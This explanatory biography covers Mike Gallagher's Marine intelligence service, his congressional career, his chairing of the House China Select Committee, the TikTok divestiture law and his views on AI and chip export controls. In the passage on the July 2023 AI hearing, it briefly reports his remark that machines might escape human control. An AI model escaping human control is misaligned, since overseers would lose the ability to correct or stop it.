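# Mike Gallagher: Marine officer, Wisconsin congressman, Palantir executive

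## How did Gallagher get from Marine intelligence to Congress, and what did he do there before 2023?

Mike Gallagher, born in Green Bay, Wisconsin, on 3 March 1984, is a Republican politician and former Marine Corps intelligence officer. He now heads the defense business of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. From January 2017 to April 2024 he represented Wisconsin's 8th district, the north-eastern part of the state around Green Bay, in the US House of Representatives. In January 2023 he became the first chair of a new House select committee on American competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), hereafter the Select Committee.

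### Arabic, Iraq and a doctorate

Gallagher began studying China late in his education. At Princeton he switched from Spanish to Arabic as he became interested in security. He graduated with a BA in 2006 after writing his thesis on "asymmetric threats" in the Middle East, meaning enemies who are too weak to win a conventional war and use other means, such as terrorism. He joined the Marines that year, served on active duty for seven years, and left as a captain.

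Gallagher specialized in counterintelligence and human intelligence. Human intelligence is information that comes from people rather than from intercepted signals or satellite pictures. Counterintelligence means finding and stopping people who are spying on your side or preparing to attack it. Marine teams that do both are small and work close to the troops they serve. They recruit local informants, question detainees, cross-check accounts and write reports that a commander can act on.

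Most of the difficulty in this work lies in deciding whom to believe. In *Rep. Gallagher*, a late 2023 interview with the podcaster Jordan Schneider, Gallagher said an officer has to make that judgment about both detainees under interrogation and sources cultivated for months. His unit and the one before it had both hunted a particular man and several times thought they knew exactly where he was. A source finally led them to him, hiding inside a couch. Gallagher says the episode taught him humility, and that he now applies a "Lance Corporal test" to Washington's decisions, asking how they will look to the junior Marine who has to carry them out.

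He deployed twice to Anbar province in western Iraq, in 2007 and 2008, and commanded intelligence teams at Al-Qa'im on the Syrian border. On one tour he took over a team from Matt Pottinger, later a deputy national security adviser to Donald Trump. The historian Andrew Roberts brought this up with him in the Hoover Institution's *The China Threat* (2024). Gallagher left Al-Qa'im thinking the United States had won. ISIS later occupied the town, and in The American Interest's *Fixing Congress, Fighting China* (2019) he blamed Barack Obama's withdrawal from Iraq for leaving a vacuum. He did not mention that the Bush administration had agreed the withdrawal date with Iraq in 2008.

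His official US Export-Import Bank biography, *Mike Gallagher*, adds that he served on General David Petraeus's assessment team at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East. It also lists three years in the intelligence community, with tours at the National Counterterrorism Center and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). At least some of that time overlapped with his seven years in the Marines, since he was serving as a Marine during his year at the DEA.

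Meanwhile, he earned a master's in strategic intelligence from National Intelligence University (2010), a master's in security studies from Georgetown (2012) and a doctorate from Georgetown (2015). Some profiles, such as the Hudson Institute's *Mike Gallagher*, list a third master's, in government, which Georgetown awards on the way to the doctorate and which Gallagher calls "sort of fake".

His dissertation, "Changing Course: The Sources of Strategic Adjustment", examines why states change their grand strategy, using the Truman and Eisenhower administrations as cases. Part of the argument, he told Schneider, concerns the presidents themselves. Political psychologists score leaders for "conceptual complexity", the degree to which they see shades of gray, by coding their unscripted interview answers. Gallagher came to think this measurement was "totally bogus". He said foreign policy experience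 is easier to measure, but researchers had measured it badly. Harry Truman rates historically low on the usual scale of experience, even though he had led the wartime Senate investigation of defense spending that made him vice president. He rates higher on a better scale. Gallagher found prospect theory more useful. This is the finding from psychology that people feel losses more sharply than equal gains and will gamble to avoid them.

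The other part is about how a president decides. One chapter covers Project Solarium, the 1953 exercise in which Dwight Eisenhower had three teams each argue for a different strategy toward the Soviet Union. George Kennan, the diplomat who had framed the policy of containment, led the first. Gallagher sees the exercise as a president forcing real dissent before he chose. The historian Richard Immerman has argued that Eisenhower had more or less settled on a version of Kennan's option beforehand. Gallagher "slightly" disagrees. The disagreement matters because, if Immerman is right, Solarium served to win officials over to a decision and is poor evidence that open debate produces better strategy.

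Gallagher has drawn on this period ever since. In 2019 he told The American Interest that the United States stood with China roughly where it had stood with the Soviet Union between 1948 and 1953, but without a shock like the invasion of Korea to rouse the public. In a 2023 interview for the Hoover Institution, he discussed the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, when Eisenhower obtained advance authority from Congress to use force and put cruise missiles on the island. He argued that a fourth crisis would demand at least as much. He also taught a course on the Korean War with Aaron MacLean. FDD's *Mike Gallagher*, a publications list at a Washington think tank, includes their July 2023 essay on how America forgets that war while China remembers it. Gallagher concedes that years spent on the 1940s and 50s incline him to see parallels, and that Communist China "is not Soviet Russia".

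### From Senate staff to a safe seat

After the Marines, Gallagher became the lead Republican staffer for the Middle East, North Africa and counterterrorism on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In February 2015 Scott Walker, then governor of Wisconsin, hired him as a foreign policy adviser for his presidential campaign. Walker dropped out that September, and Gallagher took a job in Green Bay with Breakthrough Fuel, a supply-chain company. Then the local congressman, Reid Ribble, decided not to run again.

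Gallagher had never run for office before the August 2016 Republican primary, in which he took 74% of the vote against Frank Lasee, a state senator, and Terry McNulty, a village president. He had assumed that voters would care about little besides the economy, but there were terrorist attacks that year, and people asked him whether it was safe to go to a Green Bay Packers game. He won the general election that November by 25 points in a district he recalls Trump carrying by 18.

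| Year | Gallagher | Nearest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 62.7% | Tom Nelson (Democrat), 37.3% |
| 2018 | 63.7% | Beau Liegeois (Democrat), 36.3% |
| 2020 | 64.2% | Amanda Stuck (Democrat), 35.8% |
| 2022 | 72.2% | Paul David Boucher (independent), 15.8% |

The jump in 2022 says little about his popularity, since the Democrats had no candidate on the ballot.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

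His largest legislative success before 2023 came through the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress authorized in August 2018 to develop a strategy for defending the country against cyberattack. Gallagher co-chaired it with Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine. The commission was named after Eisenhower's Project Solarium, the exercise Gallagher had written about in his dissertation. HSToday, a homeland security news site, listed its members as two senators, two representatives, four executive branch officials and six private experts.

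The law directed the commission to weigh several approaches, including deterrence, building international norms, and "persistent engagement", which means continually disrupting attackers on their own networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020). The commissioners borrowed Eisenhower's method. They gave different strategies to different teams, tested the results against opposing arguments, and brought in outside "red teams" to look for weaknesses. They also conducted more than 300 interviews.

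The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published its strategy, "layered cyber deterrence", on 11 March 2020. Nuclear deterrence works mainly by threatening a terrible reply. That threat is hard to apply to the "millions of daily intrusions" described in the co-chairmen's letter in the commission's *CSC Executive Summary* (2020), because most are too small to justify retaliation. The strategy therefore added two layers to the threat. The commission's *March 2020 CSC Report* (2020) explained that the United States would work with allies to promote responsible behavior online and would deny attackers the benefits they had long enjoyed, chiefly by making American networks harder to break into and quicker to recover. The capacity to strike back and penalize attackers backed up both layers. The stated aim was to make serious attacks less likely and less damaging, a more modest goal than preventing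 them.

The commission made more than 80 recommendations. The Congressional Research Service judged that nearly 50 might need legislation, and the commission supplied 57 legislative proposals. Its best-known recommendation was to create a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director in the Executive Office of the President. Responsibility for cybersecurity was spread across many agencies, and in King's favorite phrase there was "no single throat to choke". The commission also recommended strengthening the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects government networks and critical infrastructure. It wanted the government to plan how to restart the economy after a crippling attack, and each chamber of Congress to set up a permanent committee on cybersecurity.

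Congress adopted much of this in the defense authorization act for 2021, which it passed over Trump's veto on 1 January of that year. The act created the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Chris Inglis, one of the commissioners, became its first head. It also required the economic recovery plan and let CISA hunt for intruders on other agencies' networks. It helped that the defense bill passes every year, unlike most other authorizing bills, and that the commission had four sitting legislators to press its case.

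Congress did not create the new cybersecurity committees, which would have required existing committees to give up jurisdiction. Gallagher had already met that obstacle elsewhere. He still regards the cyber director as a model. In *How Rep. Gallagher Would Fix Congress and Beat China*, an interview with Schneider and Li-Schwartz (2023), he suggested something similar for economic policy toward rivals, where the Treasury, the Commerce Department and Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, each act independently.

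### Trying to change the House

In November 2018, at the end of his first term, Gallagher published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "How to Salvage Congress". He had arrived in Congress blaming its members for its troubles, but he now thought that "the problem is a defective process" and the way the House distributes power. The Hoover Institution's *How to Fix Congress—And Why* (2019) quoted his line about the process.

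His explanation begins in the 1970s, when reformers elected after Watergate set out to break the hold of corrupt committee chairs. They succeeded, but much of the chairs' power went to party leaders, and Republicans moved more of it to the Speaker in the 1990s. A member today gains little by mastering a committee's subject and a lot by raising money and appearing on cable news. Meanwhile, Congress has handed its authority to the president through vague laws and emergency powers.

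His first remedy was to let committee members elect their own chairs. Under the Republicans' rules, a Steering Committee made up mostly of leaders and regional representatives nominated the chairs, and the full party conference ratified its choices. Gallagher's amendment would have changed this for every committee except Rules, Budget and House Administration, whose heads the party leader appoints, according to Roll Call's *House Republicans to Consider Changing the Way They Select Committee Leaders* (2018). The Steering Committee would still have assigned members to committees, so leaders would have kept considerable influence. Even so, House Republicans voted the amendment down on 15 November, and they rejected the idea again four years later, Axios (2022) reported.

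Gallagher's second remedy was to have members work in Washington for longer stretches. He told PBS Wisconsin's *Gallagher on How to Fix Congress* (2018) that members fly in on a Monday or Tuesday, spend two or three frantic days there, much of it raising money, and then fly home. They barely know one another, and most do not read the bills they vote on. He proposed three five-day weeks in a row, followed by a full week in the district; by 2024 he preferred two weeks on and two off. He also wanted to merge the committees that write policy for federal agencies with those that fund them, because so much policy now ends up in huge last-minute spending bills.

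Term limits were his most popular idea and the hardest to enact. His plan allowed six House terms and two Senate terms, or twelve years in each chamber, and exempted all sitting members except the newest class. Trump endorsed it in May 2018. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 1995 that limiting congressional terms requires a constitutional amendment, which needs approval from two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states.

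The plan also fits poorly with the rest of his program. Gallagher wants committees to build expertise, but term limits remove the people who have it. House Republicans already limited their committee leaders to three terms, and Roll Call counted five who had retired that cycle because they had reached the limit. Gallagher answers that politics has become a career whose main activity is fundraising, and that he can think of no other way to fix this.

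To explain why none of his proposals passed, Gallagher points to the last serious attempt, in 1993. He concluded from the postmortems that it failed because sitting committee chairs would not give up power. He told Schneider and Li-Schwartz that a weak Congress also suits many members, who can write an angry letter to an agency without taking responsibility for the outcome. Republicans had also just lost the House, so from January 2019 Democrats controlled the calendar and the committee structure, and Gallagher could hope to change only his own party's rules. Norm Ornstein, a scholar of Congress, called the proposals constructive but thought they were unlikely to be adopted.

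### Trump and 6 January

Gallagher voted with Trump's position 93.8% of the time in 2017–18 and 84.2% in 2019–20. Democrats controlled the House in the second period and chose what came to the floor, so the drop may not reflect a change in his support for Trump. He criticized Trump's firing of the FBI director, James Comey, and opposed tariffs on allies that were justified on national security grounds. In February 2019 he was one of 13 House Republicans to vote against the national emergency Trump had declared on the southern border. He had voted for border funding and agreed that there was a crisis, but he objected that a later Democratic president could declare an emergency over climate change or guns in the same way.

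He reasoned similarly about the 2020 election. On 3 January 2021, he and six other House Republicans said they would not join their colleagues' challenge to the results. They gave some credence to Trump's allegations of fraud but argued that Congress had no authority to change the outcome. When rioters broke into the Capitol three days later, Gallagher called it "absolute banana republic crap" and appealed to Trump to "call this off".

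Afterward, he opposed holding Trump to account through Congress. On 9 January he signed a letter asking President-elect Joe Biden to persuade the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, to stop the impeachment, and on 13 January he voted against impeachment. In May he and 174 other House Republicans voted against an independent commission to investigate the attack. He said he preferred investigations held out of public view, and that the bill lacked language to keep the commission from interfering with more than 400 criminal prosecutions.

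The worry about prosecutions was legitimate, since public testimony can complicate a trial, but it was a reason to amend the bill more than to defeat it. Gallagher had also spent three years complaining that the legislature would not check the president. He acted on his principle when he argued that Congress should leave the electoral count alone, but it did not lead him to support either of the main steps the House took to examine what Trump had done.

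## What did he do as chair of the House committee on China?

### A committee that could not pass bills

On 10 January 2023, three days after Kevin McCarthy became Speaker, the House voted 365–65 to create the Select Committee, and McCarthy put Gallagher in charge. Taiwan News reported that 146 Democrats voted in favor and that all 65 opponents were Democrats. McCarthy told the House that he had the idea among the graves of American soldiers in Normandy, during the 75th anniversary of D-Day. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement*, a 2024 feature on the committee's record, gives Gallagher most of the credit.

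Democrats had declined to join an earlier Republican task force on China, which produced more than 400 recommendations. In the floor debate on the new committee, published in the Congressional Record as *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023), their doubts were more about tone than subject. Judy Chu, who chaired the Asian Pacific American caucus, warned that xenophobic talk about China leads to violence against Asian Americans. Mark Takano asked why the existing committees could not do the work, and voted no. Jim McGovern shared some of these worries but voted yes, and McCarthy promised him that the committee would not be partisan. Gallagher said Americans had no quarrel with the Chinese people, who were often the CCP's first victims.

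*H. Res. 11* (2023), the House resolution that created the committee, allowed it to investigate, compel testimony, hold hearings and send policy recommendations to the standing committees by 31 December 2023, but gave it no authority over any bill. A proposal on tariffs had to go through Ways and Means, and one on apps through Energy and Commerce. Since Democrats held the Senate and the White House, a recommendation with only Republican support had little chance of becoming law.

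Gallagher needed the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois. According to ChinaFile, the two men focused their hearings on China's conduct and mostly avoided the Biden administration's failings. They also sent public letters demanding information from companies such as Apple and BlackRock, which a business representative compared to falling under the "eye of Sauron". Their inquiries into AI and chip exports were part of the same campaign. Picon (2023) reported in *House China select committee has energy hang-ups* that members disagreed about energy.

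The committee held its first hearing in prime time on 28 February 2023. The witnesses were Matt Pottinger and H.R. McMaster, both former national security officials under Trump; the Chinese dissident Tong Yi; and Scott Paul, who heads a manufacturing lobby. Gallagher described the rivalry as "an existential struggle over what life will look like in the 21st century". He also attacked the CCP's "friends on Wall Street" and among Washington's lobbyists, who he said would resist any effort to push back.

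Later that year the committee recommended more weapons for Taiwan and closer security ties with it. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, cast the only vote against. He told ChinaFile that colleagues who think war is close take a very different posture from those who do not, and he faulted the committee's Republicans for not voting for the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. In February 2024 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi led three other members to Taipei, where they met President Tsai Ing-wen and President-elect Lai Ching-te.

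The committee's effect on American policy is hard to measure. Its investigators found that Chinese tax programs supported exports of fentanyl ingredients, and ChinaFile credits it with getting the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small parcels. James Mann, who has written several books on US policy toward China, thinks it moved Congress beyond partisan attacks and defenses of engagement. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell, says the committee "supercharged" anti-China legislation without weighing the downsides of treating China as the greatest threat. But American policy was already moving in the direction the committee pushed, since Trump had started the trade war in 2018 and Biden had kept his tariffs.

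### "Reset, Prevent, Build"

The committee adopted its main report on 12 December 2023, less than three weeks before the deadline. Members had spent part of the summer collecting ideas outside Washington. They visited a trailer factory in Stoughton, Wisconsin, where they discussed Chinese dumping, the sale of exports below a fair price (Chalfant, 2023, *U.S. Congress puts on a China roadshow*). In New York they simulated a war over Taiwan with business leaders.

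The report makes nearly 150 recommendations in three parts, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Adopts Proposal to Reset Economic Relationship* (2023). "Reset" covers trade, "Prevent" covers keeping American money and technology from China's military, and "Build" covers research, skilled immigration and supply chains shared with allies. Together they amount to selective decoupling, which means cutting economic ties with China in sectors that matter for security while leaving other trade in place. Members disagreed about how selective the decoupling should be.

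Tariffs were the hardest issue to agree on. In 2000 Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations, the low-tariff treatment most countries receive. Before then, China's status had come up for renewal every year. The draft report recommended revoking the permanent status, but farm-state Republicans and several Democrats objected. The final text recommends that Congress move China to "a new tariff column", phased in over a short period, and consider compensating farmers if China retaliates.

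Krishnamoorthi insisted that this was not a repeal. Gallagher said normal treatment had pretty much ended with Trump's 2018 tariffs, and that an annual vote on rates for different goods would get "Congress back into the game". That fits his old complaint that Congress had handed its powers to the president. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called the report's language "alarmingly vague", and he and Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts opposed it, according to Politico's *Push for new China trade war splits Congress* (2023).

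Torres had a point, since the committee never said what the tariff rates would be. The United States imported $536 billion of Chinese goods in 2022, a sixth of all its goods imports, according to Newsday (2023). Importers generally pass tariffs on to customers. Emily Benson, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned in *Assessing the Select Committee's Report on Economic Competition with China* that prices would spike on everything from industrial inputs to consumer goods, even if the change were phased in. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, asked in *Noteworthy* (2024) how the United States would reconcile the change with its World Trade Organization commitments, and whether it would alienate allies. She thought a version with higher tariffs on goods like chips and batteries and lower ones on consumer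 goods could be better.

On export controls, the committee wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and "country-wide" bans on selling certain technologies to any buyer in China, modeled on the October 7 rules. It also asked for a review of every item classified as EAR99. Kilcrease pointed out that this is the catch-all category for goods that aren't on a control list, so officials would have to review even pencils and toothbrushes. She suggested starting from the White House's existing list of critical technologies.

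Her objection to sanctions on Huawei and other big telecom firms was more serious. She argued that financial pressure is one of the few strong weapons the United States would have in a conflict with China, and that using it now would leave less for later. But Kilcrease welcomed the proposal that large public companies disclose their exposure to China, because it would inform investors without making their decisions for them. Benson thought the plans to work with allies on supply chains and export controls would help American leadership. The committee wanted a new group of countries, like the one that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, to coordinate those controls. Kilcrease liked the aim but expected "a long slog".

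Several of the recommendations later became policy:

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stop federal agencies buying Chinese drones | Congress passed a ban in December 2023 |
| Force a sale of TikTok, or ban it | Biden signed the law in April 2024 |
| Pay in full for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from US networks | Congress added about $3 billion in December 2024 |
| Lower the $800 limit for duty-free parcels | Trump ended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025 and for other countries that August |
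| Apply export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | BIS did so in September 2025, then suspended the rule for a year that November |
| Keep federal money from the Chinese gene-sequencing company BGI | Congress passed a broader version, without naming BGI, in December 2025 |
| Create a new tariff column for China | Neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended in January 2025 |

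The table overstates the committee's influence, because many of its recommendations endorsed bills that other members had already written. Negotiators had put the drone ban into the annual defense bill before the committee adopted its report. Trump raised tariffs steeply in 2025 by declaring emergencies, so Congress did not get the annual vote Gallagher had wanted.

### The TikTok divestiture law

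The committee's leaders were most involved in the law on TikTok. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi first proposed banning the app in December 2022, and on 5 March 2024 they introduced a bill that would ban it unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it.

Gallagher made two arguments against TikTok. The first was that China could obtain Americans' data. TikTok had some 170 million American users, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. ByteDance had admitted in December 2022 that employees had used TikTok data to try to find journalists' sources. His second argument was that whoever controlled the algorithm that picks the videos could promote or bury a subject without outsiders noticing. In November 2023 he wrote in *The Free Press* that TikTok helped explain young Americans' support for Hamas. TikTok replied that young people had leaned toward the Palestinians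 in polls from before the app existed. The evidence for this second argument was weaker, and the government later acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence of China making TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

The law forbids app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update a covered app, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. It does not punish anyone for using TikTok. Congress named ByteDance and TikTok directly, and the president can add another app if it lets users share content, has more than a million monthly users, and is controlled by a company tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A 20% stake held by people or firms from one of those countries counts as control. The president must first find a significant threat to national security, give public notice and report to Congress. Sites mainly for product, business or travel reviews are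 exempt.

A sale counts only if the president determines that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that its American business has no operating relationship with the old owner, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or agreement to share data. The second condition matters because Gallagher's worry about content would remain if the new owner still depended on ByteDance for the algorithm.

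The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50–0 on 7 March. That day TikTok sent users a notice urging them to call Congress, and their calls swamped members' offices. Gallagher thought this showed how a foreign-controlled app could interfere in lawmaking. The House passed the bill 352–65 on 13 March, although Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, now opposed the bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, voted no, arguing that shutting down media platforms is what America's adversaries do.

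The Senate did not take up the bill. House leaders then gave ByteDance more time to sell TikTok, about nine months instead of six, and attached the measure to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Biden signed the package on 24 April 2024.

TikTok and a group of its creators sued. They argued that the law would silence 170 million people, that Congress had singled out one platform because it disliked what people might see there, and that Congress could have addressed the data problem with milder measures. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices reasoned that the law depended on who controlled the app, not on what anyone said there. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening speech substantially more than necessary.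 They found that the law met this test because it served to keep Americans' data from China.

The Court did not base its decision on Gallagher's other argument, the danger of propaganda, and found that Congress would have passed the law over data concerns alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's choice not to rely on that argument, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The law would have been much harder to defend if the government had relied only on the danger of propaganda.

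TikTok went offline for some hours on 18 and 19 January 2025. Trump, who had changed his mind about the app, took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He kept extending the reprieve for a year. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if binding sale agreements were in place, which did not exist in January.

On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's threshold. It licenses its algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data, and ByteDance keeps advertising and online shopping. Trump had declared in advance that the arrangement qualified. Licensing the algorithm seems hard to reconcile with the law's ban on cooperating over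 it, but the law lets the president decide whether the arrangement qualifies.

### "No Substitute for Victory"

While Congress was still working on the TikTok bill, Pottinger and Gallagher (2024) set out the wider strategy in *No Substitute for Victory*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They credited Biden with stronger alliances and tighter technology controls, but thought he was wasting these gains by seeking better relations with Beijing. In their view, his policy of "managing competition" repeated the détente of the 1970s, when Washington eased tensions with Moscow and the Soviets used the time to arm. They argued that the United States should instead try to win, and accept more friction along the way.

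They said winning meant that China's leaders would give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that China would end up "free from communist dictatorship". They disavowed war, subversion and forcible regime change. They proposed to rearm, reduce China's economic leverage and recruit allies. They wanted defense spending to rise from about 3% of GDP to 4 or 5%, and an extra $20 billion a year for five years to deter an attack on Taiwan. They also proposed trade agreements with Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and work visas for defense specialists from allied countries.

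Fareed Zakaria called the strategy "a big mistake" in *The Washington Post*. Gallagher and Pottinger replied in the same paper with *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), saying he had listed the risks of acting but ignored the consequences of not acting. *Foreign Affairs* then published *What Does America Want From China* (2024), by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, which contained three critiques and an answer.

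Rush Doshi, who had just left Biden's National Security Council, agreed with much of the diagnosis. He noted that the administration was already doing much of what the essay proposed, and called the $20 billion fund "genuinely novel". But he objected to the goal, arguing that if Chinese leaders concluded that Washington wanted the end of CCP rule, they would have little reason for restraint, and a crisis might come before America had rebuilt its weapons industry. Weiss and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, added that outside pressure is as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it.

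Gallagher and Pottinger answered that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable. They relied on Richard Pipes, a historian who advised Ronald Reagan and argued in 1984 that only failure at home would make the Soviet Union less aggressive. But *What's the Endgame for US-China*, in Jordan Schneider's newsletter ChinaTalk, noted that Reagan's confrontational approach brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1983, and that the Cold War's peaceful end also required Mikhail Gorbachev. Xi Jinping has publicly scorned the Soviet party for letting itself fall.

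Paul Heer, formerly the top US intelligence analyst for East Asia, rejected the diagnosis itself. He thinks Beijing wants power and influence, not the collapse of the West or a world of autocracies, and that a stable world suits it. He also expected China to read the essay as a call for regime change despite its authors' disavowals. They replied that they wanted communism to "subvert itself", and that Beijing had felt an existential threat even when Washington was welcoming it into the world economy. If so, blunt talk does less harm than Heer supposes. Doshi's worry remains, though, because a leadership that already fears for its survival can become more afraid.

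They also argued over how China compares with the Soviet Union. Doshi wrote that China was the first rival in a century to pass 60% of American GDP. Gallagher and Pottinger put China at 65% and cited a CIA estimate of 57% for the Soviet Union in the 1970s, which makes the two look similar in size. But the Soviet Union was never a major supplier of goods to the United States, and Gallagher and Pottinger conceded that disentangling from China would be much harder.

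Doshi, Weiss and Steinberg all predicted that allies would balk. The naval blogger cdrsalamander, in *Keeping an Eye on the Long Game*, thought Japan, the Philippines and Australia would welcome a firmer America. The National Interest's *Why Trying to 'Defeat' the Chinese Communist Party Could Backfire* took a middle position, arguing that Washington should press harder than Biden had, but with the aim of staying ahead of China rather than defeating the party.

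### China's sanctions

On 21 May 2024, about a month after Gallagher left Congress, China's Foreign Ministry banned him from the country, froze any assets he had there and forbade Chinese organizations and individuals to deal with him. The ministry acted under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and accused him of interfering in China's internal affairs and undermining its sovereignty, China Daily reported.

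China announced the sanctions a day after the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, congratulated Lai on his inauguration as Taiwan's president, the Associated Press (2024) reported. WorldECR's *China sanctions former Wisconsin Congressman for Taiwan support* (2024) also mentions Beijing's anger at Gallagher's trip to Taipei in February. The ministry referred only to Gallagher's remarks and actions in general, so it is not certain that either event triggered the sanctions.

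## What has he argued about AI and chip exports to China?

### The case for an American lead

Gallagher also chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and information technology. On 18 July 2023 he opened its hearing on AI in war by talking about the Korean War, in which one side had the advantage in firepower and the other in manpower. He said AI might make war more destructive or might keep soldiers out of danger. He added that machines might now escape human control, which had not been possible in the early Cold War.

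He did not choose between these. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript *Man and Machine* (2024), he was convinced only that if the CCP won the AI competition, it would "likely use that technology for evil", perfecting a totalitarian surveillance state and exporting the model, while the free world would "at least have the chance of using it for good".

The fear about surveillance is well founded, since China has used facial recognition to control the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and its companies sell camera systems abroad. But China built much of this without leading in AI, so an American lead would not by itself stop it. A lead would matter more for military power and for whose systems other countries buy.

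The witnesses disagreed about how secure that lead was. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said China's military spent 1–2% of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon spent 0.1–0.2% and wasted most of the data it collected. Scale prepares data for AI systems and sold to the Pentagon, so it stood to gain if Congress agreed with him. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute was more hopeful because he thought the new language models had moved the advantage toward the United States and chip controls were holding China back. He suggested limiting Chinese cloud services next.

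### Regulating AI, and whether to trust Beijing

Six days before the hearing, Gallagher and Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, had talked with Elon Musk on Twitter for about an hour. Musk, who owned Twitter and had launched his AI company xAI that day, said he would pause work on "digital superintelligence" if he could, but thought that was unrealistic. He wanted policymakers to study AI for a few years before moving to oversight, and suggested an industry body like the film studios' Motion Picture Association, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*.

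Khanna wanted a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, or a commission of experts, because Congress "lacks the knowledge" to judge advanced AI itself. Gallagher doubted that such an agency could keep up. NTD quoted him as saying that even a sensible law passed that year "might be outdated very quickly", and that the "core dilemma" was to find a "dynamic regulatory model without stifling innovation".

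His worry about speed applies more to laws than to agencies. Congress creates agencies partly so experts can revise rules without new legislation. Requiring approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs, could still be too slow for AI, but Gallagher did not explain what a dynamic process would look like or who would run it. At the hearing he asked Wang whether the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI could be the basis for guardrails shared with close intelligence allies, then NATO, then other countries. Wang agreed and said the Pentagon now needed to test whether its systems followed them. But those principles cover the military's own use of AI and do not bind companies that sell to the public.

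Musk and Gallagher disagreed most sharply about China. Edgerton reported that Musk put China on "Team Humanity", while Gallagher put the CCP on "Team Genocidal Communism". Musk had recently been to Beijing, where he told officials that a superintelligence could unseat the CCP. He thought this warning had resonated and that China would join an international framework for regulating AI. He conceded that he had "some vested interests" in China; Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai.

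Gallagher asked what other international framework the Chinese Communist Party had ever helped. He pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and said that sharing it with China had been "a total, pandemic-level disaster", according to The Washington Times (2023). That example assumes Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which American intelligence agencies have disagreed about.

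In his September 2023 speech *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks on the Threat of the CCP's Critical Technology*, he said China's leaders "fear AI that they do not control", rather than AI itself. That gives them a reason to regulate it, as Musk had argued. But Gallagher argued that their rules protect the party: Chinese censors had blocked ChatGPT, and Xi wanted AI to reflect "core socialist values". China did sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and a year later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement has an enforcement mechanism, so they are weak evidence against Gallagher's view.

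### How Nvidia got around the October 7 rules

BIS issued the October 7 rules in 2022 to keep China from buying the chips used to train advanced AI, or the machines that make them. A chip needed a license only if it had both a computing score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The computing score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The transfer rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results.

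Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a license. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but avoided the rule because its link ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. The reduced link speed made training across many chips somewhat slower. Nvidia made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

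| Nvidia chip | Computing score | Link, gigabytes per second | License needed under 2022 thresholds? | License needed under 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

On 28 July 2023 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi (2023) asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to lower the 600-gigabyte threshold in the export rules enough to prevent "clever engineering", and to consider how to stop Chinese firms from renting the computing power they could not buy. A lower threshold could have covered the A800, but Nvidia could then have slowed the chip's link again to stay below it.

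BIS closed that loophole on 17 October 2023 by dropping the transfer test, so any data-center chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a license, however slow its link. BIS also added a test of computing power per square millimeter of chip to stop buyers from reaching the same total by combining smaller chips. It asked for public comment on cloud computing.

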